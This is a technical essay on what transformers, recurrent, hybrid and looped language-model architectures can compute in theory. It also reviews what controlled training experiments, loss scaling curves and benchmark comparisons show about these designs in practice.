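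The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by constant-depth circuits whose gates take any number of inputs and include threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least *k* of its inputs are 1, so these circuits are good at counting. Suppose the input has a 1 for each moment when someone flipped a light switch and a 0 for every other moment. If the number of 1s is odd, the light ends in the opposite state from where it started. A TC⁰ circuit can check this with the same few levels of gates whether the input has ten entries or ten million.

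NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve using gates with at most two inputs. Doubling the length of the input adds only a fixed number of levels. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) that the logarithm is only 16 to 20 for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens. A tree of these gates can replace a threshold gate, so NC¹ includes all of TC⁰. The earlier result on shuffled variables depends on the open question of whether NC¹ includes anything more.

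A transformer is close to a constant-depth circuit. Each layer works on all positions at once, attention adds up values from many positions much as a threshold gate counts its inputs, and the number of layers stays the same however long the text is. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) summarises an earlier proof that a TC⁰ circuit can imitate any fixed-depth transformer that answers in one pass. The proof assumes that each number inside the transformer has on the order of log *n* bits for a text of *n* tokens.

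### Why the number of cups matters

A TC⁰ circuit can track three cups, even though the order of the swaps matters. If the three positions are arranged in a circle, every rearrangement is a rotation, a mirror flip, or both, and every swap involves a flip. For each swap, the circuit first counts the earlier swaps. If that number is odd, the circle is flipped at that point. The circuit then adds up the rotations, subtracting those that happen while the circle is flipped. Both stages only require counting, so a fixed number of levels is enough for a list of swaps of any length.

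Four cups need more counting stages, but still a fixed number. The rearrangements of five cups can't be split into counting stages this way. Mathematicians call a group of rearrangements solvable if it splits into a chain of these stages. The smallest group that is not solvable consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps.

The failure of one method does not rule out a cleverer one. The stronger reason is David Barrington's 1980s theorem that a game with five cups can carry out any NC¹ computation. To compute an AND gate on two input bits, *x* and *y*, a player chooses two rearrangements of the cups, *a* and *b*. The player performs *a* if *x* is 1, then *b* if *y* is 1, then undoes *a* if *x* is 1, then undoes *b* if *y* is 1. If either bit is 0, the remaining moves cancel out and every cup returns to its starting position. If both bits are 1, the cups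 end up in a different arrangement, provided that doing *a* before *b* differs from doing *b* before *a*. The final arrangement therefore shows whether both bits are 1.

With five cups, some choices of *a* and *b* produce a rearrangement of the same kind, which can serve as *a* or *b* in the next gate. With four or fewer, nesting the trick deeply enough always leaves every cup where it started. Each level of gates makes the list of moves about four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a list whose length is polynomial in the size of the input.

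If a constant-depth circuit could track five cups through every list of swaps, it could therefore solve every problem in NC¹, and the class of problems such circuits can solve would equal NC¹. Unless the two classes are equal, no fixed-depth transformer can track the cups through lists of every length in a single pass. The same limit applies to any problem that includes cup tracking as a special case. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found a sequence of twelve chess moves that swaps two pieces, and used it to prove that working out a chess position from a list of each move's start and end squares is at least as hard as tracking the cups.

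### Recurrent layers play the same game

A Mamba layer can update its state only in a limited way, although a recurrent layer seems well suited to the task because it reads the list in order and updates a state. At each token, a Mamba layer only multiplies each number in its state by a factor and adds a new value. This never moves a number from one slot to another, as a swap would require. The factors also give the same product in any order, while the result of a shuffle depends on the order of the swaps.

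Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal used this weakness to prove that a fixed stack of Mamba layers stays within TC⁰. They wrote the state as a sum of products of these factors and showed that a TC⁰ circuit can compute such products. The same limit holds for S4, an older state space model without selection. Like a transformer, Mamba cannot track five cups at every length, even though it has a state.

They also showed that one change to the design removes the limit. If each token can select a full matrix that mixes the slots of the state, a single layer can track the cups through a list of any length. DeltaNet does something similar with a simpler matrix. Suppose its memory holds 7 for position 1 and 3 for position 2. To swap them, the layer uses the key *k* = (1, −1)/√2, which represents the difference between the two positions, and writes no new value. The update then multiplies the memory by

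$$I - \beta k k^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\beta/2 & \beta/2 \\ \beta/2 & 1-\beta/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

With *β* = 1, every entry of this matrix is one half, so both positions end up holding 5 and the cups become indistinguishable. With *β* = 2, the matrix swaps the two values exactly.

The original DeltaNet keeps *β* between 0 and 1, so it can blend two cups but cannot swap them in this way. Extending the range to 2, which mathematicians call allowing negative eigenvalues, let DeltaNet learn the shuffled Python variables in the experiment by Siems and colleagues. Merrill and colleagues built the extended range into Olmo Hybrid, but they note that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 use recurrent layers without it. The proof that layers with the extended range can track five cups therefore does not cover some of the best-known released hybrids.

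Recurrent networks from before the transformer were more powerful still, because they passed the state through a nonlinear function at every step. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues place the designs in a hierarchy of classes, each of which contains the one before it:

$$\mathsf{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathsf{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathsf{PNC}^1 \subseteq \mathsf{L} \subseteq \mathsf{NC}^2 \subseteq \mathsf{P}$$

Transformers and Mamba can only solve problems in TC⁰. DeltaNet can solve the hardest problems in PNC¹, a class based on logarithmic-depth circuits that do arithmetic. Nonlinear recurrent networks can solve the hardest problems in L, the class of problems a computer can solve with working memory that grows only logarithmically with the size of the input. One such problem is deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. With enough numerical precision, these networks can solve the hardest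 problems in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

This power makes networks with nonlinear updates slower to run in parallel. Logarithmic depth is 16 to 20 at lengths of 64,000 to a million tokens, and Merrill, Jiang and colleagues estimate that simulating DeltaNet multiplies it by only about 3. Problems in L are likely to need depth that grows with the square of the logarithm, which is 256 to 400 at those lengths. Developers moved to linear updates to train on long texts in parallel, and appear to have given up some expressivity as a result.

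### Adding depth or written steps

If the number of loops has a ceiling, a looped transformer still has fixed depth, and the negative theorem still applies. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) describes a looped transformer in which the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input's length. It has a repeating block of eight layers followed by nine final ones, and it can solve any puzzle with a fixed set of states. This includes the five-cup puzzle, which has 120 possible arrangements. The extra depth lets the model merge neighbouring swaps in rounds, the same shortcut that works for a long program.

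By the same construction, 32 layers, as in a small Llama 3.1 model, are enough for an ordinary transformer to handle lists of up to 107 swaps, if each swap is one token. Eighty layers, as in the version with 70 billion parameters, are enough for about 440,000 swaps, so every four extra layers double the length. Suitable weights certainly exist for lists of these lengths, and a better construction might go further. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that other ways of enlarging the model are less efficient. Without extra depth, the width of the layers would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the list.

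Transformers can solve harder problems when they loop more. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, analysed transformers that receive blank filler tokens, known as padding, after the input. The padding contains no intermediate results, but it lets the model do more computation in parallel. With enough padding, a transformer that loops (log *n*)ᵈ times can solve exactly the problems that threshold circuits of that depth can solve.

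*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* argues that looping in depth still does not let a model track a state indefinitely. A looped transformer processes all positions in parallel, so if the state after swap 500 depends on the state after swap 499, the later state has to be in a higher layer. Each update moves the state further up, so adding loops only delays the point at which the model runs out of layers.

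This does not contradict the logarithmic theorem, because the two results concern different problems. Any list of swaps, however long, amounts to one of 120 rearrangements, so a model can combine swaps 400 to 500 before it knows where the cups were at swap 399. The argument in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* concerns arbitrary update rules. With many of these, a model has to know one state before it can work out anything useful about the next, so merging updates in rounds doesn't help. The paper also acknowledges the logarithmic theorem but notes that the theorem does not cover learning.

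According to the paper, a model that follows arbitrary rules must update its state one position at a time, so it can't process the whole text in parallel during training. Nonlinear recurrent networks have the same limitation. DeltaNet avoids it by using only linear updates, which are enough for the cups example but not for every set of rules.

A chain of thought supplies the missing connection, since the model can write out the new arrangement, such as CBADE, after each swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can track five cups if the number of steps it writes is proportional to the length of the list of swaps. With polynomially many steps, a transformer can simulate any circuit of polynomial size, so it can compute anything an ordinary computer can compute in polynomial time.

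A few written steps add much less. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a transformer limited to a logarithmic number of steps stays within L. Assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that the number of steps needed for the hardest puzzles with a fixed set of states, including the five cups, must grow faster than the logarithm of the list's length. As the list gets longer, the number of written steps therefore has to grow considerably faster than the number of loops would.

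### Copying, and what hybrids add

Recurrent layers have the opposite weakness, because their fixed-size state limits how long a string they can reliably copy. Suppose a model must read a random string of *n* bits and then repeat it. A state of *b* bits can take only 2ᵇ values, but there are 2ⁿ possible strings, so if *n* is larger than *b*, at least two strings must leave the layer in the same state. The model then writes the same output for both, and at least one copy is wrong. This proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about circuits. Attention avoids the problem because its cache grows with the text.

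In practice, a recurrent model can be far from this limit. According to Merrill and colleagues, the state of one recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid contains about 550,000 numbers and takes up 1.05 MiB, however long the text. An ordinary attention layer of comparable dimensions needs 512 MiB after 32,000 tokens. But 1.05 MiB is 8.8 million bits, enough in principle to store about half a million random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. If a purely recurrent model fails on a much shorter text, the cause is probably interference between the items stored in its state, which this proof does not address.

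Writing out intermediate steps helps a recurrent model less than it helps a transformer, because the recurrent model has to compress those steps into the same small state that holds its input. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, under mild assumptions, one-layer recurrent networks with a chain of thought are still exponentially weaker on some algorithmic problems than transformers that also use one.

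Hybrids combine the two kinds of memory. In one task, each of the five cups hides a slip with a page number from a long book. Someone shuffles the cups, then asks for the first word on the page whose number is under the cup in position 1. The formal version, which Merrill and colleagues call state-based recall, replaces the book with a long list of 0s and 1s. The task occurs in ordinary code when a program swaps variables and then uses one to look up an entry in a list.

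A transformer can look up the page, but it cannot follow arbitrarily long shuffles unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. A recurrent model can follow them but cannot store arbitrarily long books. A hybrid can do the whole task by tracking the slips with recurrent layers and then finding the page with an attention layer. It can also look up all five words with attention first and then shuffle them with recurrent layers.

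Merrill and colleagues used Barrington's theorem to prove a broader result, that a hybrid with enough padding can solve every problem in NC¹. One such problem is evaluating a long formula of nested ANDs and ORs. The attention layers translate the problem into a list of swaps of five objects, and the recurrent layers carry out the swaps. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, neither kind of layer can solve all of these problems alone, even with padding.

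Replacing attention layers can also remove abilities, so hybrids are not simply better than transformers. Ye and colleagues studied chains of lookups in which each answer determines where to look next, such as finding an employee's manager, then the manager's office, then that office's phone number. They proved that one full-attention layer followed by 4,096 recurrent layers cannot carry out a certain chain of two lookups, while three full-attention layers can. Longer chains need more attention layers, and adding recurrent layers does little to make up for missing ones. This proof also doesn't depend on an unproved separation. Ye and colleagues note that a transformer with a single layer can also complete these chains if it writes out its steps.

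The proof applies only when the model is extremely small relative to its input. For two lookups, the product of the number of heads, their dimension and the bits per number must be at most *n*^(1/1024), where *n* is the input length in tokens. For a layer with 32 heads of 128 numbers at 16 bits each, the input would have to be at least 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ tokens long. The theorem separates the designs in principle, but it gives no reason to expect a hybrid to fail on any text a computer could store.

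Recurrent layers may also help with this kind of task. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that a hybrid with one attention layer needs resources that grow at least as fast as √*n* to combine two lookups. The known lower bound for a single attention layer without recurrence is much higher, at *n* log *n*. However, the hybrid may actually need more than √*n*, so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that recurrence helps.

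### From theorems to real models

The negative result for five cups applies to a transformer that must handle inputs of every length, while real models have a maximum. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), gives 256,000 tokens as an example. By Merrill and Sabharwal's figures, there are weights with which an 80-layer transformer would track the cups through lists longer than that, so the negative result does not make the game impossible for large models at such lengths. For a 32-layer model, such weights are guaranteed to exist only up to 107 swaps, and the negative result does not show where failure begins.

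The difficulty also depends on how the problem is written. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal say that standard chess notation may make a position easier to track than a list of squares does, because it names the piece that moves. They also point out that tracking objects in a story falls outside the hardest class of problems in one published format, but inside it in a slightly different format. These are worst-case results, so a transformer could get most of the swaps in ordinary programs right even if no transformer can get every possible list of swaps right.

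The results depend heavily on the precision assumed. Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16, however long the text. Svete and colleagues show that transformers with fixed precision and constant depth are limited to AC⁰, the class of constant-depth circuits without threshold gates. These circuits provably cannot track five cups at every length, so with fixed precision the negative result holds even if TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. But Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal argue that fixed precision is too strict an assumption, because it would prevent a transformer from spreading its attention evenly over a long enough text. Svete and colleagues also found that layer width and the exact form of attention made no difference once the model had enough padding and precision.

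If precision is allowed to grow, the negative result depends on the unproven assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. No one has even proved that any problem in P lies outside TC⁰. This is probably a smaller weakness than the others, because few theorists expect TC⁰ and NC¹ to be equal.

A more serious weakness is that what a design can express may differ from what it learns, as the shuffled Python variables showed. In a small experiment by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, transformers and Mamba needed more layers for longer inputs even on a 60-state puzzle that a TC⁰ circuit can solve at constant depth. Either those designs cannot express the constant-depth solution, or training did not find it. Trained models do sometimes differ in roughly the way the theory suggests, and Li and Merrill found this for Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026).

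The most important qualification to these proofs is that a transformer with a chain of thought can solve five cups, state-based recall and nested formulas at any length, given enough room to write. The proofs therefore do not identify tasks that a complete AI system of this kind cannot do. The architectures often still differ in how much work a task takes. Writing out five letters after each of 440,000 swaps would take 2.2 million tokens if each letter were one token, while a suitable DeltaNet layer would make one small update per swap and write nothing. The written record is easier for a person to check than DeltaNet's state, though.

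*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* argues that the need to write everything down is itself a serious limitation. The paper calls written reasoning a "cop out" for inferences that people make automatically. In one example, a man takes his fishing pole to "the bank", and Gemini 2.5 Flash treats it as a riverbank. But when asked whether he will find an ATM there, the model answers that he very probably will. The paper attributes this mistake to results flowing only upward through the model's layers. The model settles the word's meaning in a late layer, so earlier layers can't use it when they process the words that follow. A model could write down the meaning of every ambiguous word, but this would make even simple reading slow and expensive.

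Even writing information down may not help a model use it later. In another example from the paper, Gemini 3 picks the number 42 in its reasoning text during a guessing game, then answers "lower" when the user guesses 42. These are single conversations with older models, and according to the paper, newer models make the bank mistake much less often. The objection that written reasoning takes more steps has firmer support. For the cup game, a looped transformer needs a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, while the obvious written method needs a new line for every swap.

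## What controlled training experiments show

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. To test that, researchers train two designs under the same conditions and compare the results. Most compare loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. At a loss of 2.5 nats, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 8%.

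### What a fair comparison holds equal

Training one model of each design is not enough, because a given size may happen to suit one of them better. A stronger method starts with a fixed amount of training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. An ordinary transformer needs about six operations per parameter for each training token, so a budget of *C* operations pays for *N* parameters and *D* tokens when

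$$C \approx 6ND$$

For a given compute budget, a model that is too large trains on too little text, while one that is too small lacks the capacity to make full use of its training text. Researchers therefore train models of several sizes at each budget and record the lowest loss, which gives a curve of loss against compute for each design. The compute-equivalent gain of one design over another is the ratio of the budgets at which their curves reach the same loss.

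A controlled comparison should train both designs on the same text and tune each separately. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (*Parcae*, 2026) found that an earlier looped design trained successfully at only the lowest of five learning rates, because the vectors inside the loop could grow without limit. They then restricted how strongly each loop carries forward the previous loop's vector, and the model trained successfully at all five rates. A comparison using the earlier design would have measured this instability as well as the value of looping.

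Loops also make it harder to decide what to hold equal in a comparison. In an ordinary transformer, more parameters mean more computation per token, so models matched on one are roughly matched on the other. A looped model with two opening layers, a core of four layers that runs four times, and two closing layers applies 20 layers to each token. It takes about as much compute to train and run as an ordinary 20-layer transformer of the same width, but stores only about 41% as many parameters.

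If researchers match the two designs by parameters, the looped model does much more computation and costs more to run. That comparison suits a phone maker whose devices have limited memory. If they match layer applications, the looped model has fewer distinct weights, and the comparison tests whether reusing a layer is as good as adding a new one. A developer who rents hardware by the hour may prefer to match training time, which depends on how efficiently the chips run each design.

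### Constant gains and growing gains

Some of the unpredictability in text is beyond any model, so loss approaches a floor *E* instead of zero. Above the floor, it tends to fall as a power of compute:

$$L(C) - E = k\,C^{-\gamma}$$

Suppose that *γ* is 0.05 and that a new design's loss above the floor is 3% lower than the old design's at every compute budget. A developer can then match the new design's loss by training the old design with 0.97^(−1/0.05), or about 1.84, times as much compute. This factor is the same at any model size.

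Suppose instead that the new design has a steeper curve, with an exponent of 0.055, and that the two curves cross at some compute budget. At *x* times that budget, the old design needs *x*^0.1 times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss. This factor is about 2.5 at 10⁴ times the crossover budget and 6.3 at 10⁸ times, and it grows without limit. The advantage is hard to notice at first because at ten times the crossover budget, the new design's loss above the floor is only about 1% lower, a difference that a slightly better learning rate could also produce. Below the crossover, the new design is worse. Small experiments can therefore lead researchers to reject a design that would do better at a larger scale.

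Leaving out the floor distorts these comparisons. If the floor is 1.9 nats and two designs reach losses of 2.50 and 2.44, the second loss is 2.4% lower in total but 10% lower above the floor. With an exponent of 0.05, the compute-equivalent gain is 1.6 if calculated from the total losses and 8.2 if calculated from the losses above the floor. The total losses also get closer as both designs approach the floor, even when the compute-equivalent gain stays constant, so a narrowing gap does not show that an advantage is fading. The floor is hard to estimate. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) fitted separate curves to four designs trained on the same text and got floors ranging from 1.56 to 1.69.

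### The switch from LSTMs to transformers

The last major change of architecture is a natural benchmark for the next one. Before the transformer, language models were usually long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are recurrent networks with nonlinear updates. The proofs show that such networks can compute more in one pass than transformers can. If expressivity determined how well a design predicts text, the switch to transformers would have made prediction worse.

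In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and small transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million. The transformers' compute advantage grew with scale. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to get within 3.4 nats of the irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 nats.

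Four improvements made to the transformer since 2017, by contrast, gave a roughly constant gain across scales. Gundlach and colleagues undid them, including newer ways to encode position and normalise the vectors, to build a "retro" transformer, and its scaling curve had almost the same slope as the modern one's. Most of the individual changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicted a total factor of 21.7, but the combined changes gave only 7.9.

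Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves and estimated that transformers were about 77 times more efficient than LSTMs at the compute levels of 2017, and 352 times more efficient at the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10²² operations. The 2023 estimate assumes that developers still followed the 2020 advice of Kaplan and colleagues, which put too much of any extra compute into larger models and too little into data. Correcting the balance increased efficiency by a further factor of 3.7.

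These larger figures are much less certain than the measured ones. They extend a trend by several orders of magnitude from networks with fewer than 30 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change them a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Of the earlier studies they review, several found that architecture hardly affects the exponent, but one on speech found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) instead fitted a single factor to published results. It estimated that the transformer's advantage over earlier and competing designs was equivalent to 7.2 times the compute, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. A single factor would fit poorly if the true gain grows with scale, which may partly explain the wide interval.

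Average loss does not identify a class of tasks that LSTMs fail, so this evidence does not meet the test for a qualitatively new capability. But it does show how a difference in efficiency could become a practical barrier. A 29-fold gap is easy to make up when training a tiny model, but no one could make up a gap of several hundredfold on the world's largest training run.

An architecture's measured efficiency gain also depends on the model it is compared with. Many current transformers use mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only a few of many small feedforward networks. Compared with LSTMs, these models appear to become about 63% more efficient each year, because developers keep training them with more compute, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain over ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of two. A proposed successor therefore has to beat a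 current transformer, preferably at several scales.

### Looped models

The best-known results for looped models do not come from comparisons at equal compute. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. They report that its scores on reasoning tests rose, sometimes dramatically, as they added loops, up to the computing load of a model with 50 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues trained their Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The Ouro models matched the results of ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters.

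Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop the Loopies!* that the larger Ouro model runs its layers four times, so it does about as much work per token as an ordinary model with 10.4 billion parameters. Its match with a 12-billion-parameter model is therefore roughly what one would expect from the compute alone. (Their equivalent figure for Huginn, 112 billion, is too high, since only half of its eight stored layers repeat.) Ouro saves a great deal of memory, but its headline result is no evidence that looping makes better use of compute.

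Prairie and colleagues' Parcae models show the same problem in a more tightly controlled comparison. At four sizes from 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, Parcae beat ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters and the same data. The largest scored 28.4 on Core, a collection of general benchmarks, against 25.5 for the transformer of the same size. The version with 770 million parameters came close to a transformer with 1.3 billion. But Parcae ran the middle third of its layers eight times on average, so it applied about 3.3 times as many layers to each token.

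Prairie and colleagues also compared models with 140 and 370 million parameters at equal compute, using each budget for either more loops or more text. Looping generally scored lower at the smallest budgets and higher at the largest. With 370 million parameters, the looped model scored 15.2 on Core against the ordinary model's 16.8 at 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, tied with it at twice that budget, and scored 20.1 against 18.1 at four times. The looped model's scores rose faster with compute, but the number of parameters stayed fixed throughout. At the largest budget, the ordinary model trained on roughly 58 billion tokens, or more than 150 per parameter, while a common rule of thumb is about 20. A developer with that much compute would normally train a bigger model, which this experiment didn't include.

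Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis did include bigger models. They trained 116 networks at six budgets, from 4.64 × 10¹⁷ to 2.15 × 10¹⁹ operations. Every network applied 20 layers to each token, but the core ran once, twice, four times or eight times, with correspondingly fewer stored layers. They then fitted one formula to all the results:

$$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

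Here *N*ₒₙ꜀ₑ is the number of parameters that each token uses once, *N*ᵣₑ꜀ is the number in the loop, and *r* is the number of loops. The exponent *φ* measures how much looping helps. Running a layer four times would be as good as having four different layers if *φ* were 1, and the repeats would add nothing if it were 0. The fitted value was 0.46 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.53), so running a layer four times was as good as having about 1.9 separate layers but took as much compute as four. A looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

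At equal compute, looping made the models worse. The loss was 0.03 to 0.06 nats higher with two loops and 0.09 to 0.12 nats higher with eight. Schwethelm and colleagues tested the four-loop design again at about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 20 times their largest regular budget, and the gap was 0.061 nats, within its earlier range. The part of the loss that can be reduced shrinks with scale, so an unchanged gap becomes a larger share of it and gives no reason to think that looping catches up.

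Better connections between loops can improve these results. When Schwethelm and colleagues gave the looped models two parallel streams of vectors, which the network learns to mix, *φ* rose to 0.65. The two-loop design then matched or beat the ordinary transformer at some budgets. *Loopback Transformer* (Ouyang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a more consistent advantage. In an ordinary loop, each pass adds its changes to the running vector at full strength, so early changes can never fade. Loopback stores the changes separately and learns how much weight to give each one. At five sizes from 191 million to 3 billion parameters, it reached a lower loss than standard transformers with the same training tokens and number of layer applications, while storing 40% to 75% as many parameters in its layers.

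The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In both studies, only the looped models received the improved connections. An ordinary transformer can use similar connections between its layers, and Schwethelm and colleagues acknowledge that this would probably raise their baseline, though they expect only a modest change. Loopback's lead may therefore come partly from the improved connections. Rankings also vary with the training setup. *StateLoop* (Song, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared looped designs with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens, and Parcae did slightly worse than a plain loop. The paper's own design, which carries an extra memory from loop to loop, did best, and at a smaller size its lead grew when training used more loops. But the paper did not compare it with an unlooped transformer of equal compute.

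Gao and colleagues ran the largest comparison. Their looped model, Loopie, runs every layer twice before moving on to the next. It uses mixture-of-experts layers and has 20 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active for each token. The ordinary model has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. They trained both models on 800 billion tokens, and Loopie had the higher average score on eight benchmarks after about 600 billion. The looped model also scored higher in smaller comparisons, where the ordinary models had 0.15 to 1 billion parameters.

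Gao and colleagues call this comparison compute-matched, but they matched the time per training step, not the number of operations. Storing fewer layers frees memory during training. They used that memory to process larger batches on each device, which made the hardware more efficient, and used the time saved to train a larger model. They estimate that Loopie's main layers perform about 1.42 times as many operations as the rival's. A developer paying for hardware by the hour still benefits. But the result does not show that looping gets more out of each operation, and a rival with 42% more compute might have kept its lead.

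Looping compares better with ordinary transformers on separate kinds of task than on average loss. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained looped models with 730 million parameters on 336 billion tokens, along with two ordinary transformers. One ordinary transformer had 28 layers, the same number the looped models stored. The other had 2.9 billion parameters and 112 separate layers, as many as the looped models applied to each token. The table gives scores for a version that loops only its middle layers. The last column shows how much of the gap between the two ordinary models' scores it closed.

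| Test | 28 layers, no loops | 28 layers, looped to 112 | 112 separate layers | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 25.2 | 28.6 | 38.8 | 25% |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 21.3 | 28.7 | 42.1 | 35% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 39.9 | 47.3 | 54.9 | 49% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 12.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 | 57% |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 31.0 | 39.0 | 40.9 | 81% |
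| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29.1 | 62.0 | 64.2 | 94% |

Looping did little for recall of facts but recovered nearly all the benefit of extra depth on school mathematics. This fits the earlier finding that loops add computation steps but not capacity to store knowledge. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found something similar with a four-layer model looped up to 12 times. On simple reasoning tasks, extra depth from looping raised accuracy 1.19 times as much as extra depth from new layers. However, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on mathematical word problems at their smaller budgets.

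Even so, in Huang and colleagues' tests, the model with 112 separate layers beat every looped version on all ten benchmarks, for about the same compute. The results were closer with mixture-of-experts layers. They report that a looped model trained on 500 billion tokens beat an ordinary one on DROP and GSM8K and matched it on MATH500, with equal compute and 75% fewer stored parameters. This is probably the best evidence that looping suits reasoning, but the ordinary transformer performed about as well and was far from failing.

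Prairie and colleagues found that the gains from giving a trained model extra loops level off near the average number used in training. If looping opened up new kinds of problem, one might expect the extra loops to let the model solve more of them. They contrast this result with earlier work on small artificial tasks, where extra loops did extend what a model could solve. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn on GSM8K with instructions not to write out its reasoning. Huginn was much less accurate than when it reasoned in text, however many loops it used. The paper also examined Huginn's internal vectors on arithmetic problems and found little sign of a hidden chain of steps, though it does not rule one out.

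None of these experiments found a class of tasks that looped models can do and ordinary transformers of equal compute cannot. They also used far less compute than today's largest models. The ordinary transformer in the Loopie comparison used about 1.4 × 10²² operations, close to what Gundlach and colleagues take as typical for notable models in 2023. At the growth rate they cite, 4.1-fold a year, the typical figure would be about 70 times higher in 2026.

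### Hybrids compared token by token

An average loss can also hide improvements on some kinds of text and declines on others. To look for such differences, Li and Merrill gave the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid the same prose, code and markup, and subtracted one model's loss from the other's at every token.

The hybrid did better than the transformer on most kinds of token. In prose, its advantage was 0.038 nats on content words, such as nouns and main verbs, and 0.024 nats on function words, such as "the" and "of". An advantage of 0.038 nats means that the hybrid gave the correct word a probability about 4% higher. The difference between the two kinds of word remained after Li and Merrill controlled for each token's frequency and difficulty. The hybrid's advantage almost disappeared where the text repeated a long earlier phrase, and it was smaller for closing brackets than for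 opening ones.

Li and Merrill then wrote artificial passages to test particular skills. One passage introduced two people of different genders and roles, added up to about a thousand tokens of filler, and then mentioned one of the roles, after which the model had to supply the right pronoun. Another linked two characters to different attributes, and the model later had to identify which character had a given attribute. The hybrid did better than the transformer on both. The transformer did better on a third passage, which opened a bracket or tag that the model later had to close with the matching one.

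This pattern partly agrees with the theory. The proofs show that attention has an advantage in copying from earlier text, and here the hybrid's lead vanished on copied phrases. But the passages about people only require a model to store a fact and retrieve it later. Nobody in them swaps roles, so the results provide little evidence about the five-cup problem, where the proofs predict the largest difference. A gain of a few percent in probability is also far from a new capability, and a comparison of one pair of models at one size cannot show whether the gain grows with scale.

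Li and Merrill suggest reporting loss separately for different kinds of token during development. They compared a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model in trial runs with about a billion parameters. On copied tokens, the models with attention beat the recurrent one. On the other tokens that tend to favour hybrids, the designs differed more clearly than in overall loss. If a new architecture had a steeper curve for one kind of problem, a measurement like this might reveal it long before the average loss did.

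### Small puzzle solvers

Some of the most striking claims for new architectures come from very small networks that solve visual puzzles. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to keep only the cells filled in both halves of the grid. An answer counts only if every cell is correct.

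ARC Prize found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's performance came much more from repeatedly refining its answers than from its hierarchical design. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025) also solves puzzles by running a small network over and over. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that both systems learn the test puzzles by adjusting their weights and give each puzzle its own label. Unlike a language model given examples in a prompt, they therefore cannot work out an unfamiliar rule from the examples alone.

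The company Pathway built BDH-CQ to try to remove that limitation. The model has 150 million parameters, and its weights stay fixed during the test. As it reads the example grids, it updates a recurrent memory. It then processes the new grid repeatedly, using the memory on each pass, and produces an answer without writing out any reasoning. It solved 118 of the 400 puzzles in the public evaluation set, or 29.5%, with two attempts at each. Engdahl and colleagues put the cost at $0.0007 per puzzle, based on hardware time.

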